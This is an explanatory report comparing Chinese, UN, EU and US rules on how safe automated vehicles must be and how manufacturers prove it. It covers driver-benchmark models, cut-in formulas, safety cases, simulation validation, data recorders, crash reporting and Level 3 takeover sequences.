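| China | "at least the safety performance level of a competent and attentive human driver", without "unreasonable safety risks to users or other road users" | issued standard, in translation |
| UN | "free from unreasonable safety risk" and "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" | summary of the January 2026 draft |
| EU | no unreasonable risk compared with manually driven vehicles in comparable services; as a guide, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation | 2022 text of Regulation 2022/1426 |
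| United States | no "unreasonable risk of accidents", or of death or injury in an accident | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act |

The English version of the Chinese criterion comes from Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). The Chinese wording, as 新华社 reported it, refers a little more precisely to a driver who is performing the driving task at that moment. The system is therefore compared with someone already watching the road, not with a Level 3 user who has just looked up from a film.

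"Careful" means slightly more than "attentive". An attentive driver notices a cyclist, and a careful one also leaves room for the cyclist to wobble. The difference may be small in practice, because China's June draft separately required the system to anticipate risks and keep a suitable distance.

The UN wording appears in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It is probably still in the adopted text, since the later revisions mainly concerned fallback and data recording.

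UN Regulation No. 157 defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, so the two halves of the UN criterion require nearly the same thing. The definition concerns the overall level of risk, which means a system could meet it despite being worse than a careful driver in some situations, if it were much better in others. An authority could also apply the comparison to each situation separately. Cars that have an excellent overall record but brake late for motorcycles could pass under the first reading and fail under the second.

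US courts have partly defined "unreasonable risk". In 1975, a federal appeals court ruled on truck wheels that had collapsed, often under overloaded vehicles. It held that NHTSA could establish a defect by showing more than a trivial number of failures, and that foreseeable misuse by owners did not excuse the manufacturer. The test is not based on a careful driver, but NHTSA can treat a recurring driving error as a failure. Waymo had a good average safety record but still recalled its software in December 2025 because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses.

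The Chinese government's September 2026 industry plan aims for automated vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. This policy goal goes beyond the legal minimum, and manufacturers do not have to meet it to get a car approved.

### One death in ten million hours

The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation means one death in ten million hours. It appears as an indicative figure in a footnote to the 2022 regulation and is based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the system poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, so manufacturers should check the consolidated text before relying on the footnote.

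Road safety statistics usually count deaths by distance, so the comparison with human drivers depends on the average speed.

| Average speed | Distance per death | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 250 million km | 4 |
| 50 km/h | 500 million km | 2 |
| 100 km/h | 1 billion km | 1 |

NHTSA's early estimate of the 2024 death rate in the United States was 1.20 per 100 million miles, or about 7.5 per billion kilometres. The rate in Great Britain is about 3 per billion kilometres. At an average of 50 km/h, the EU figure is nearly four times as strict as the American average and somewhat stricter than the British one.

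Because the criterion is set per hour, it allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. A taxi that averages 25 km/h in city traffic could cause 4 deaths per billion kilometres, which is worse than the British average, and still meet the criterion. A motorway system averaging 100 km/h would only have to match the human rate on British motorways, which is roughly 1 death per billion kilometres and includes tired and drunk drivers. The leniency towards slow vehicles is presumably one reason the footnote refers to comparable services.

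If a company registered 1,500 driverless taxis, the yearly EU limit for one type, and each ran for 12 hours a day, the fleet would operate for about 6.6 million hours a year. The criterion would then correspond to roughly one death every 18 months.

A company can't demonstrate such a low rate before launch through test driving alone. Even with no deaths, it would need about 30 million hours of driving to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The figure works better as a target from which engineers derive more specific ones, such as how often the system may fail to detect a pedestrian.

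### Four kinds of situation

The Chinese standard applies its general criterion to four types of scenario: normal driving, risk, failure, and driving outside the system's operating conditions.

In normal driving, such as when another car merges ahead and leaves plenty of room, the system should slow down a little and carry on. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, an analysis of the consultation draft, quotes a rule for this class of situation that the system's driving behaviour "shall not result in a collision". The draft also required the system to obey traffic law and interact safely with other road users. The collision rule is close to an absolute duty. Read literally, it might even cover a crash in which an inattentive driver hits the automated car from behind, though Sidley worked from an AI translation, which may have blurred the difference between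 causing a collision and being in one.

The same merge becomes a risk scenario if the other driver swerves in just ahead. The system may be unable to avoid a collision, so an absolute duty to avoid one would make no sense. The draft required the system to minimise the overall risk, reduce the severity of any collision and stop afterwards.

In a failure scenario, something goes wrong with the car, such as a blocked camera or a brake fault. A system leaves its operating conditions when, for example, it drives into fog too thick for its sensors. In both cases, the system has to recognise the problem early enough to hand over control or reach a safer state.

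The UN texts divide the task in a similar way. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers nominal, critical and failure situations and treats the operational design domain separately. The EU's 2022 rules also had separate requirements for ordinary traffic, critical situations, failures and the limits of the operating conditions.

Most of the disagreement about how safe a system must be concerns risk scenarios, specifically which crashes a car should avoid when someone else makes a mistake. Everyone accepts that the car should not cause a crash in ordinary traffic.

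### When must the car avoid a cut-in?

UN Regulation No. 157 answers that question with a formula for one common mistake, a slower car pulling into the lane ahead. The system must avoid the collision if

**TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s**

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until impact if neither car changes speed. The closing speed *v* is the difference between the two cars' speeds in metres per second. The measurement is taken when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

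In the formula, the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the car brakes, and the other term allows for braking at 6 m/s² until it matches the other car's speed. The duty applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

If the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and a car doing 70 km/h pulls in front, the closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. The threshold is then 8.33 / 12 + 0.35, or about 1.04 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 metres at that closing speed. The system must therefore avoid a crash if the gap is 10 metres, but the formula does not require it to if the gap is 7 metres. In that case, the system must still reduce the danger at least as well as a competent and careful driver could.

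If the other car were travelling at only 40 km/h, the threshold would be 1.74 seconds, or 29 metres. Doubling the difference in speed more than triples the required gap, because the braking part of the gap rises with the square of that difference.

For crashes that its formulas do not cover, Regulation No. 157 offers two computer models of a careful driver as guidance. In one, which consists mainly of reaction times, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that a car drifting out of its lane is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². At a closing speed of 30 km/h, this driver needs about 16.5 metres to avoid a crash. That is more than the 8.7 metres above partly because the model starts earlier, when the other car has only begun to drift.

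The other model, developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses fuzzy logic, so it can rate a situation as partly unsafe. The modelled driver brakes gently when a gap begins to look too small and harder as the danger grows.

An engineer can run thousands of simulated cut-ins through either model. If the modelled driver avoids a crash, the automated system should avoid it too. This test turns "competent and careful" into a boundary between preventable and unpreventable crashes. Japanese carmakers have developed this approach further, and the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) also limits the analysis to a "reasonably foreseeable range" of situations. Somebody must still judge how rare a manoeuvre has to be before a manufacturer can ignore it.

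### How far ahead must the car see?

In China's June approval draft, the forward detection range for a Level 3 car on a motorway or urban expressway was 50 metres at up to 60 km/h, rising linearly to 130 metres at 120 km/h, according to 汽车显微镜. These figures may have changed in the issued standard. The draft also included emergency braking at more than 5 m/s².

Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) when it detects a stationary lorry in its lane. If the brakes take half a second to act, it travels 16.7 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 5 m/s² takes another 111.1 metres, so the car needs about 128 metres to stop, 2 metres less than the required range.

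| Speed | Stopping distance (0.5 s delay, 5 m/s²) | Required range in the draft | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 36 m | 50 m | 14 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 90 m | 15 m |
| 120 km/h | 128 m | 130 m | 2 m |

The margin is smallest in the cases where a crash would be most severe. If the delay were one second instead of half a second, the car would hit the lorry at about 43 km/h. Even with the half-second delay, it would need just over 200 metres to stop on a slippery road where it could brake at only 3 m/s². A car that can brake harder than 5 m/s² on a dry road has a larger margin than the table shows, so the minimum is defensible for good conditions. In snow or heavy rain the system has to drive more slowly, and the detection figures alone do not ensure that it will.

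UN Regulation No. 157 also requires 130 metres at 120 km/h, and its figures for most higher speeds are calculated the same way. The Chinese drafters probably took their 130-metre figure from that regulation.

Sidley noted that the consultation draft tied a Level 3 car's permitted speed to its perception and braking. Under the June figures, a car whose sensors reached only 100 metres ahead would be limited to about 98 km/h. The manufacturer could fit better sensors or accept a lower top speed.

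According to 汽车显微镜, the draft also barred normal lane changes that would force a following vehicle to brake at more than 3 m/s². If that vehicle were approaching 30 km/h faster and its driver took a second to react, the gap would need to be about 20 metres.

### Do the model drivers behave like careful people?

A model of a careful driver is useful only if it matches how careful people drive. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested the two models in Regulation No. 157 on 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded people's everyday driving. In each near-crash, another vehicle had cut in and the human driver had avoided a collision. The researchers simulated these events with each model in place of the human driver.

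One model generally braked later than the people had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The other braked much earlier than they had, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the models need substantial improvement if regulations are to include them.

The late model is more worrying for safety because a manufacturer could show that its system did as well as the regulation's careful driver even if the car crashed where ordinary people did not. A car that followed the early model might brake for every slight drift, which would be unpleasant for passengers and might surprise the driver behind.

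All 38 events were near-crashes, so the sample excluded drivers who reacted too late and crashed. The late model might look better against a sample that included collisions. But a regulation based on a competent and careful driver should not use a model that crashes where real drivers avoided a collision, even in only three of 38 cases. The criticism therefore seems fair for cut-ins.

People also differ in what they do once they have noticed the danger. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put volunteers in a driving simulator and had an oncoming car unexpectedly cross into their lane. Whether the volunteers braked or steered, and whether they crashed, depended heavily on how uncertain the other car's path was. The researchers warn that someone reviewing the crash in hindsight, knowing which way the other car went, can easily conclude that a careful driver would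 have steered the other way.

Developers have built stricter models of their own. In 2022 Waymo published a model of a driver who is never impaired and is always watching the hazard. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, the company put this model in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's automated driving system avoided 75%. Few real drivers are that attentive, so this is a harder test than a comparison with the average driver, but Waymo built both the model and the system being tested.

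### How often do driverless taxis crash?

Comparing crash records doesn't require a model driver. In the largest detailed comparison published in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 56.7 million miles that the company's taxis drove without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

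Serious crashes are rare, so the first of those figures is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. In a later update covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, Waymo reported a reduction of about 90% in serious-injury crashes.

Waymo employees did this work, but insurance claims support their findings. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reduction was still 90% against newer cars with modern driver assistance, which suggests that little of the advantage came from the taxis being new.

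These results are strong evidence that one company's taxis injure fewer people than average human drivers on the same kinds of streets. They don't show whether the taxis meet the Chinese or UN criterion, because average drivers include people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. A careful driver has fewer crashes than average, although nobody has measured precisely how many fewer. A reduction of 80% or 90% is large enough that the taxis could still be at least as safe as a careful driver.

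The records show much less about deaths. At the American average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in only one or two fatal crashes over 127 million miles. If the taxis averaged 25 km/h, they drove that distance in about 8 million hours, and the EU figure allows one death per ten million hours.

The results also cannot be applied to other companies. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but its data do not allow a simple ranking, because a company with more reports may have driven more miles. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, presented NHTSA's statistics on crashes in which an automated system was active in the 30 seconds beforehand, and noted that "no safety claims are being made".

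### Is "reasonable" too vague?

Sidley's lawyers objected that the Chinese consultation draft used many undefined words, such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "sufficient", which may leave approving authorities with considerable discretion. The issued standard still prohibits "unreasonable" risk in the Chinese wording that Xinhua reported, so the problem is not just a product of the AI translation.

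American defect law uses the same word, but a manufacturer can keep selling the car during a dispute, and if it contests a recall order, NHTSA has to defend its case in court. Under type approval in China and Europe, an official who finds the evidence insufficient can keep the car off the market, so a vague word puts manufacturers at a greater disadvantage there than in the United States.

Sidley also pointed out that most of the draft's numerical requirements applied to Level 3, while the requirements for Level 4 vehicles, which have nobody ready to take over, were shorter and more general.

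The usual objection to fixed numbers is that they cannot cover every road. If a child stepped out from behind a parked lorry 10 metres ahead of a driverless taxi, the taxi could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 28 km/h or less, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s². That speed might be sensible beside a school but far too slow on an industrial road at night. A table of permitted speeds would need to account for the time of day, the width of the gap, the weather and many other factors, and it would still miss some cases.

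Regulators elsewhere have accepted some of this argument. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), the California DMV recognised that "no single overarching safety standard exists" for automated driving systems, and it removed the phrase "compliance with" from its definition of a safety case.

Regulators can also set a requirement with a formula instead of a fixed number or a vague word. The cut-in formula, for example, gives a different answer for every pair of speeds, and a manufacturer can check the result before it applies for approval. Regulators could write a similar formula for hidden pedestrians if they agreed on a reaction delay, a braking rate and how close to the car a person might appear. Choosing that distance means deciding how much to slow traffic to protect pedestrians who may not be there. Regulators would have to make that decision in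 public if they used a formula. If the rule uses the word "reasonable" instead, the manufacturer decides first and an official reviews the decision later, perhaps differently from the official who handled a competitor's car.

Formulas can also be wrong, as the late-braking model in Regulation No. 157 shows, so an authority still needs a general criterion to refuse a car that passes every calculation but drives badly. Sidley's objection is strongest for Level 4 in cities, where applicants have little guidance beyond that criterion, and weaker for Level 3 on motorways, where engineers can already design to the detection distances and braking figures.

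## What proof of safety is required, before and after sale?

The Chinese, UN and EU rules require several kinds of evidence before sale, because no single test can show that a car drives as well as a competent and careful person. Someone outside the company must examine this evidence. US federal law requires no such examination of the driving system, but companies must report certain crashes once their vehicles are on the road.

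| | China | UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company processes | official review | audited safety management system | audited safety management system | no requirement |
| File on the system | safety case | safety case | hazard analysis and design documents | no requirement |
| Driving tests | company tests, then outside tests by track, road and simulation | virtual, track and real-world tests | track and road tests, with simulation if credible | no requirement |
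| Recorder for automated driving | yes | yes | yes | no requirement |
| After sale | periodic reviews; incident rules unfinished | monitoring and reporting | monitoring and reporting | crash reports, investigations and recalls |

### Three checks in China

To sell a new type of family car that drives itself on motorways at up to 120 km/h in China from 1 July 2027, the manufacturer must pass a review of its safety assurance, an inspection of its safety case and confirmatory tests by an outside body. Types already approved must comply from 1 July 2028. The 2028 date appears in the June draft and in GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the issued standard.

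The company review covers all four parts of the safety management system. For example, if a test driver reports that the car braked late for a motorcycle at dusk, the policy should specify who can delay the launch. Risk management covers how engineers judge the danger and choose a remedy. Under assurance, the company checks that the remedy works, and under improvement, it passes the lesson to teams working on other models.

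China's 2023 pilot guide for approving automated vehicles suggests what reviewers will look for. It required a dedicated development organisation with specialists in system architecture, software, simulation and vehicle testing. It also required full-time teams for functional safety, cybersecurity, software updates and other subjects. A company can document most of this with organisation charts and meeting records, which show that it can do careful work but not that it did so on the car under review.

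The safety case covers the car itself. Xiao and Ge (2026) report in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* that manufacturers must submit their safety documents before launching a new model.

The outside body then tests the car by three methods, each with its own national standard:

- On a track (GB/T 41798), inspectors can stage a dangerous event with a dummy and repeat it.
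- On the road (GB/T 44719), the car meets traffic that nobody has arranged, but inspectors cannot safely order a near-crash.
- In simulation (GB/T 47025), they can vary speeds, gaps and light across thousands of runs, provided that the simulated car behaves like the real one.

These tests are "confirmatory" because the outside body samples the company's claims and does not repeat its years of development testing.

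In October 2026, four Chinese agencies proposed stricter safety assessments for innovative vehicle designs and stricter validation of software functions, including automated driving, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

### Audits and tests under the UN and EU rules

The UN texts require an audited safety management system that covers the full life cycle, as UN News (2026) reported. The January draft called for periodic independent internal and external audits, according to Sidley.

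The manufacturer must also validate the system through virtual, track and real-world tests. Under the draft, authorities would judge whether each test environment suited its purpose, and could require demonstrations or further tests.

A June 2026 proposal suggests that the UN texts do not always require an official track test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it clarifies that several track-test paragraphs apply when confirmatory track testing "is conducted or required". China's inspection always includes confirmatory tests. An authority applying the UN texts may have more freedom to accept the manufacturer's results, which would save time but make the quality of its reviewers more important.

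In the EU, the family car would go through the audit and tests in UN Regulation No. 157. For a driverless taxi, the 2022 text of Regulation 2022/1426 requires the authority or its technical service to audit the safety management system, examine the hazard analysis and test the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The text lists scenarios for these tests, such as another vehicle cutting in, so it keeps more of the traditional test programme than the UN texts do. A company applying now should use the European Commission's consolidated version of 24 March 2026.

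### How a safety case works

A safety case divides the claim that a car is safe enough into smaller claims that engineers can test. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published a safety case framework in 2021. According to 电子技术应用's *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021), the company reasoned that no single piece of evidence could prove such a complex vehicle safe, so it needed a structured argument to connect the evidence.

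Suppose the family car's engineers identify a hazard in which low sun could dazzle the camera and make the car miss a vehicle stopped in its lane. They claim that the car will still detect the vehicle in time to stop. Their argument is that the car also has radar, which sunlight does not affect, and brakes if either sensor detects something. Their evidence is track tests facing the sun, simulations with many sun angles and recordings of motorway driving.

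Now suppose that in low sun the camera misses one stationary vehicle in 1,000, and that the radar also misses one in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same vehicle is

**P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses when the camera has missed)**

If a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss the same vehicle once in a million encounters. But wet snow on the bumper might impair the radar on the same winter mornings when low sun dazzles the camera. If the radar then misses one in 20 of the vehicles the camera misses, both fail once in 20,000 encounters, or 50 times as often.

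The claim therefore depends on the second factor, which is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 cases in which the camera missed the vehicle and the radar detected it every time. If the camera misses one stationary vehicle in 1,000, collecting those cases in ordinary driving would take about three million encounters in low sun. Engineers could collect them much sooner by covering the camera on a test track. But however many of these tests they ran, a clean car would not show them how snow on the radar affects detection.

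### What can an inspector check?

An inspector can check that this safety case links every hazard in the company's analysis to a claim and some evidence. They can compare the software version in the tests with the version the company wants to sell, ask for the recordings behind a summary, and repeat a few tests. The most useful question for the engineers is probably why they assumed that the sensors fail independently.

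Inspectors cannot establish that the list of hazards is complete. If nobody at the company thought of snow, an inspector will notice the gap only by thinking of snow independently. They also cannot examine millions of simulated runs one by one, or be sure that the company has handed over its worst results.

Machine learning makes the safety argument harder to follow. An "end-to-end" system uses one trained model to turn sensor data into driving decisions with few intermediate steps, so it may not produce separate camera and radar results to count. In November 2026 a Chinese standards committee published six draft guidance documents on vehicle AI, including one on testing such systems. They are open for comment until 10 December and would not be mandatory.

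The UN guidance for assessors should settle some smaller disputes. GlobalAutoRegs notes that a November revision covers safety management processes, test environments and the structure of a safety case. Under the revision, a system that combines live sensor data with a stored map can still be driving in "real time", according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. An inspector therefore has no reason to reject a car merely for using a stored map.

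### Can the simulation be believed?

A small error in a simulation can make a crash look like a safe stop. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 9 m/s² but the real one brakes at only 8 m/s². From 120 km/h, the simulated car needs about 62 metres to stop and the real car about 69. If the simulated car stops 5 metres short of an obstacle, the real car would hit it at about 24 km/h.

The EU's 2022 rules require a credibility assessment based on five properties:

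- capability, meaning what the simulation can represent;
- accuracy, or how closely its results match real measurements;
- correctness of its data and algorithms;
- usability, including the training its operators need;
- fitness for purpose, given the system and its operating conditions.

In the braking example, the company should find the error when it compares simulated stops with stops on a track. It would also need to repeat the comparison on wet roads, because a model tuned to dry asphalt might be wrong there.

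The UN texts also require test environments to meet credibility criteria. The June revision recorded by GlobalAutoRegs added a requirement that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. An inspector could then reject night-time results from a toolchain validated only in daylight.

China's June draft required the manufacturer to check its simulations against real vehicles. The outside body also runs its own simulations, along with the track and road tests. If all three methods cover the same manoeuvre, the results should agree, and a large difference would give inspectors a reason to question the rest of the manufacturer's simulated evidence.

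These checks cannot fully validate a simulation, because engineers can compare it only with events they have measured, and they rely on it most for events too rare or dangerous to stage. A simulator that reproduces 500 ordinary braking manoeuvres may still be wrong about a lorry shedding its load in heavy spray. Recordings of real near-crashes help, but most become available only after customers start using the cars.

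### No comparable file in the United States

The same family car can go on sale in the United States without a safety case and without a federal audit or driving test. A company may prepare a safety case anyway, as Aurora did, but no federal rule requires the company to submit it before sale.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA sent the UN drafting group an outline in October 2026 with possible chapters on safety management systems, safety cases, and verification and validation. The outline seems to be for the updated federal guidance, which will be voluntary.

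### What the car records

After a crash, investigators need to know whether the automated system was driving. China has mandatory standards for two kinds of recorder. GB 39732-2020 covers the event data recorder, which captures the crash itself, and GB 44497-2024 covers the driving data recorder, which stores data on the operation of the automated system.

China's data recorder standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its consultation draft, *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, set separate data requirements for two types of recorder, as well as requirements for storing and reading data, information security and crash resistance. The February 2026 draft of GB 44721 required automated vehicles to carry a recorder that met GB 44497-2024, according to *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

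UN Regulation No. 157 already requires a time-stamped record whenever the system switches on or off, requests a takeover or begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to Sidley, the draft of the new texts added protection against tampering and a standard format that investigators can read through an electronic interface. The manufacturer would also have to explain how to interpret the data, which is sensible because police officers may not be able to decode fault codes themselves.

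The last revisions before the vote required visual images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car at 120 km/h covers about 233 metres in seven seconds, so in the low-sun example investigators should be able to see the stationary vehicle come into view and judge whether the glare was severe. The images alone would not show what the radar had detected.

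The United States has a federal rule on what an event data recorder must store if the manufacturer fits one, but no federal equivalent of GB 44497-2024. Courts and police can use recorder data to help decide who was at fault in a crash.

### Monitoring and software updates

Some hazards appear only when many people use a system. Suppose one arises every 10 million kilometres. A development fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would encounter it about once a year. A fleet of 50,000 customers' cars, each driven by the system for 5,000 kilometres a year, would encounter it about 25 times a year. The customers' cars provide much better evidence, but they put customers and everyone around them at risk.

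The UN texts require manufacturers to watch for such events. According to Sidley, the draft required them to monitor the system in use, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to authorities and revise the hazard analysis accordingly. If reports of late braking cluster on sunny winter mornings, the company should therefore re-examine its argument about independent sensors.

The EU's 2022 text requires manufacturers to notify authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay. It also requires reports within a month on certain problems that need a remedy, and annual reports.

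In China, the safety management system must continue after sale, but SESEC notes that MIIT is still preparing supporting rules on incident management. Some local rules already go further for vehicles in trials. Shanghai's measures, for example, require companies to suspend activity immediately and report after specified serious crashes. The national vehicle-quality campaign that began in August also covers whether manufacturers keep complete logs for investigations.

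A UN task force on exchanging information about driving scenarios will hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026 and will also take over the work on recorders. If manufacturers agree to share scenario information, they could test their own vehicles against a near-crash that a competitor's vehicle experienced.

Companies usually fix faults found through monitoring by updating the software. China's GB 44496-2024 requires a management system for software updates, including those sent over the air, and has applied to new vehicle types since 1 July 2026. A 2021 MIIT policy also requires companies to get approval before adding or updating automated-driving functions through software.

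A UN document on vehicle AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, rules out cars that keep training themselves on the road. A retrained model counts as a new version, which engineers must validate again before releasing it under UN Regulation No. 156, the rule on software updates. Retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the original fault. For example, a camera model that works better in low sun might become worse at recognising vehicles in tunnels, so the company has to repeat its old tests as well as run the new one. In the United States, federal law leaves such retesting to the manufacturer.

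### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, removed some reporting requirements and extended some deadlines.

Under the current criteria in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a crash is reportable only if the system was active at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. A system switching off a second before impact therefore does not exempt the company from reporting the crash.

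| Event involving an automated driving system | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or a vehicle towed away | five calendar days after notice |
| Other property damage, if it is likely to exceed $1,000, or the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or it struck another vehicle or object | 15th of the following month |
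| Materially new information on specified points | 15th of the following month |

Level 2 cars are subject to the five-day rule, except for the towing criterion, but not to the rule on minor damage.

A company has notice as soon as it receives an allegation, even from a news report or a customer's complaint, and cannot delay its report until it has verified the facts. NHTSA wants the report while the evidence is fresh and accepts that early versions may be incomplete.

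The order currently names 106 companies. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. Roughly half of the crashes involving automated driving systems fall under the five-day rule. The agency estimates that the amendment cut the companies' annual work from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

Under the $1,000 threshold, a taxi company does not have to report a crash if, for example, a van bumps into its stationary driverless taxi and causes $800 of damage, with no injury, airbag deployment or tow. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) objected in draft comments that such a crash could be missing from the data even if the automated system had failed to detect the approaching vehicle and move away.

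AAMVA also read the monthly criteria as cumulative, so that a crash would count only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage and the taxi was either the only vehicle involved or the one that hit the other. NHTSA's notice presents them as alternatives. The monthly reports must therefore include a taxi that scrapes a bollard and causes $200 of damage, and a taxi that another car hits from behind, causing $5,000 of damage. AAMVA's objection is still valid for the $800 collision. NHTSA replies that minor collisions have been less useful in finding defects, and that it can also learn of problems from complaints and the press.

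Most of the fourteen comments on NHTSA's plan to renew the reporting requirement for three years supported it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's safety work. NHTSA rejected requests to add near-misses, total mileage and independent verification, mainly because they would increase the burden or delay reports. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation.

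Differences in how companies learn of crashes, along with the lack of mileage data, make their records hard to compare. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies with better data links learn of more crashes, so a company that tracks crashes carefully may appear to have a worse record. The order also omits near-misses. If low sun blinds the family car's sensors and its owner brakes just in time, no report is required, although the event reveals the same weakness as a crash.

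### Does document review reward paperwork?

The manufacturer writes its own safety case, chooses most of the tests and employs the people who interpret the results. Critics worry that an official with limited time will approve the best-organised file, even if another company has built a better car.

This has happened in military aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the type, with another company acting as independent adviser. An official inquiry in 2009 found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and that the work suffered from a general assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. It also concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident. The accident is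 therefore strong evidence against careless document review, but not against safety cases in general.

Companies can also withhold the most important fact. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A safety case also depends on the company disclosing what it knows, and before sale there may be no police report or outside video to check its claims against.

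Defenders of safety cases reply that the obvious alternatives are worse. Test driving takes too long to prove a low death rate. In 2016 researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, without a death, would need about 12.5 years to show that they matched the American rate. A company would have replaced its software many times by then, and most of the miles would have been driven on versions it no longer sold.

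Fixed track tests are quicker, but manufacturers can prepare for them. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by programming diesel cars to detect the test and reduce pollution only while it lasted. Fixed tests are also unlikely to include combinations such as low sun and a snow-covered radar.

The critics are right about the manufacturer's incentives, but without the safety case, inspectors would have less idea of where to look. Inspectors could use the safety case to choose tests that the company has not prepared for. In the family car's case, they would doubt the argument about independent sensors and test the car in low sun with a dirty radar. China's compulsory confirmatory tests could serve this purpose if inspectors are free to go beyond the uniform scenarios. Under the UN texts, an authority can order such a test but does not have to. NHTSA has no file to read before sale, so it might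 not learn of the weakness until one of the cars crashed.

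## How does the system hand driving back to a person?

When a Level 3 car hands back control, the person in the driver's seat may be watching a film, so the car has to keep driving while it gets their attention, check that they have taken over, and stop if they don't. UN Regulation No. 157 sets time limits for most of these steps, and China uses several of the same limits for Level 3 on motorways and urban expressways. Regulation No. 185 appears to set no single takeover time, so the manufacturer has to choose one and justify it. US federal law doesn't set a takeover time either.

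The Chinese times come from the car blog 芝能汽车 (2026). *自动驾驶L3/L4 强制国标落地* places them in Annex B of GB 44721-2026. The blog published them on 7 August, more than three weeks before the final text became public, so they probably come from the June approval draft. Based on those times, if a user never responds to a request in a car travelling at 120 km/h, the sequence would be as follows.

| Time since the request began | Regulation No. 157 and the Chinese draft | Distance covered |
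|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The request begins | 0 m |
| 4 s | Latest moment to escalate the request | 133 m |
| 10 s | Earliest start of an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre | 333 m |
| 18.3 s | Standstill, if the car brakes at 4 m/s² | 472 m |

The distances apply if the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds. Regulation No. 157 allows it to slow down earlier, which would often be sensible.

### Before the system starts

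Under Regulation No. 157, the system is off each time the car starts, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. The system must stay off unless the driver is in the seat, wearing the belt and available to take over. The road and weather must also suit the system, its self-check must find no fault, and the driving data recorder must be working.

China's draft Road Traffic Safety Law would turn part of this into a general legal duty. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Article 96 would require manufacturers and importers to prevent the automated function from being activated outside its operating conditions. It would also forbid anyone to alter the function without authorisation. An owner who fitted a device to fool the driver-monitoring camera would probably break that rule.

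An earlier draft of China's standard required manufacturers to show that users had received suitable training or instruction before first activating a Level 3 system, according to EVMagz, a news site on electric vehicles. The drafting work also included a renewed user confirmation after 30 days or a software update.

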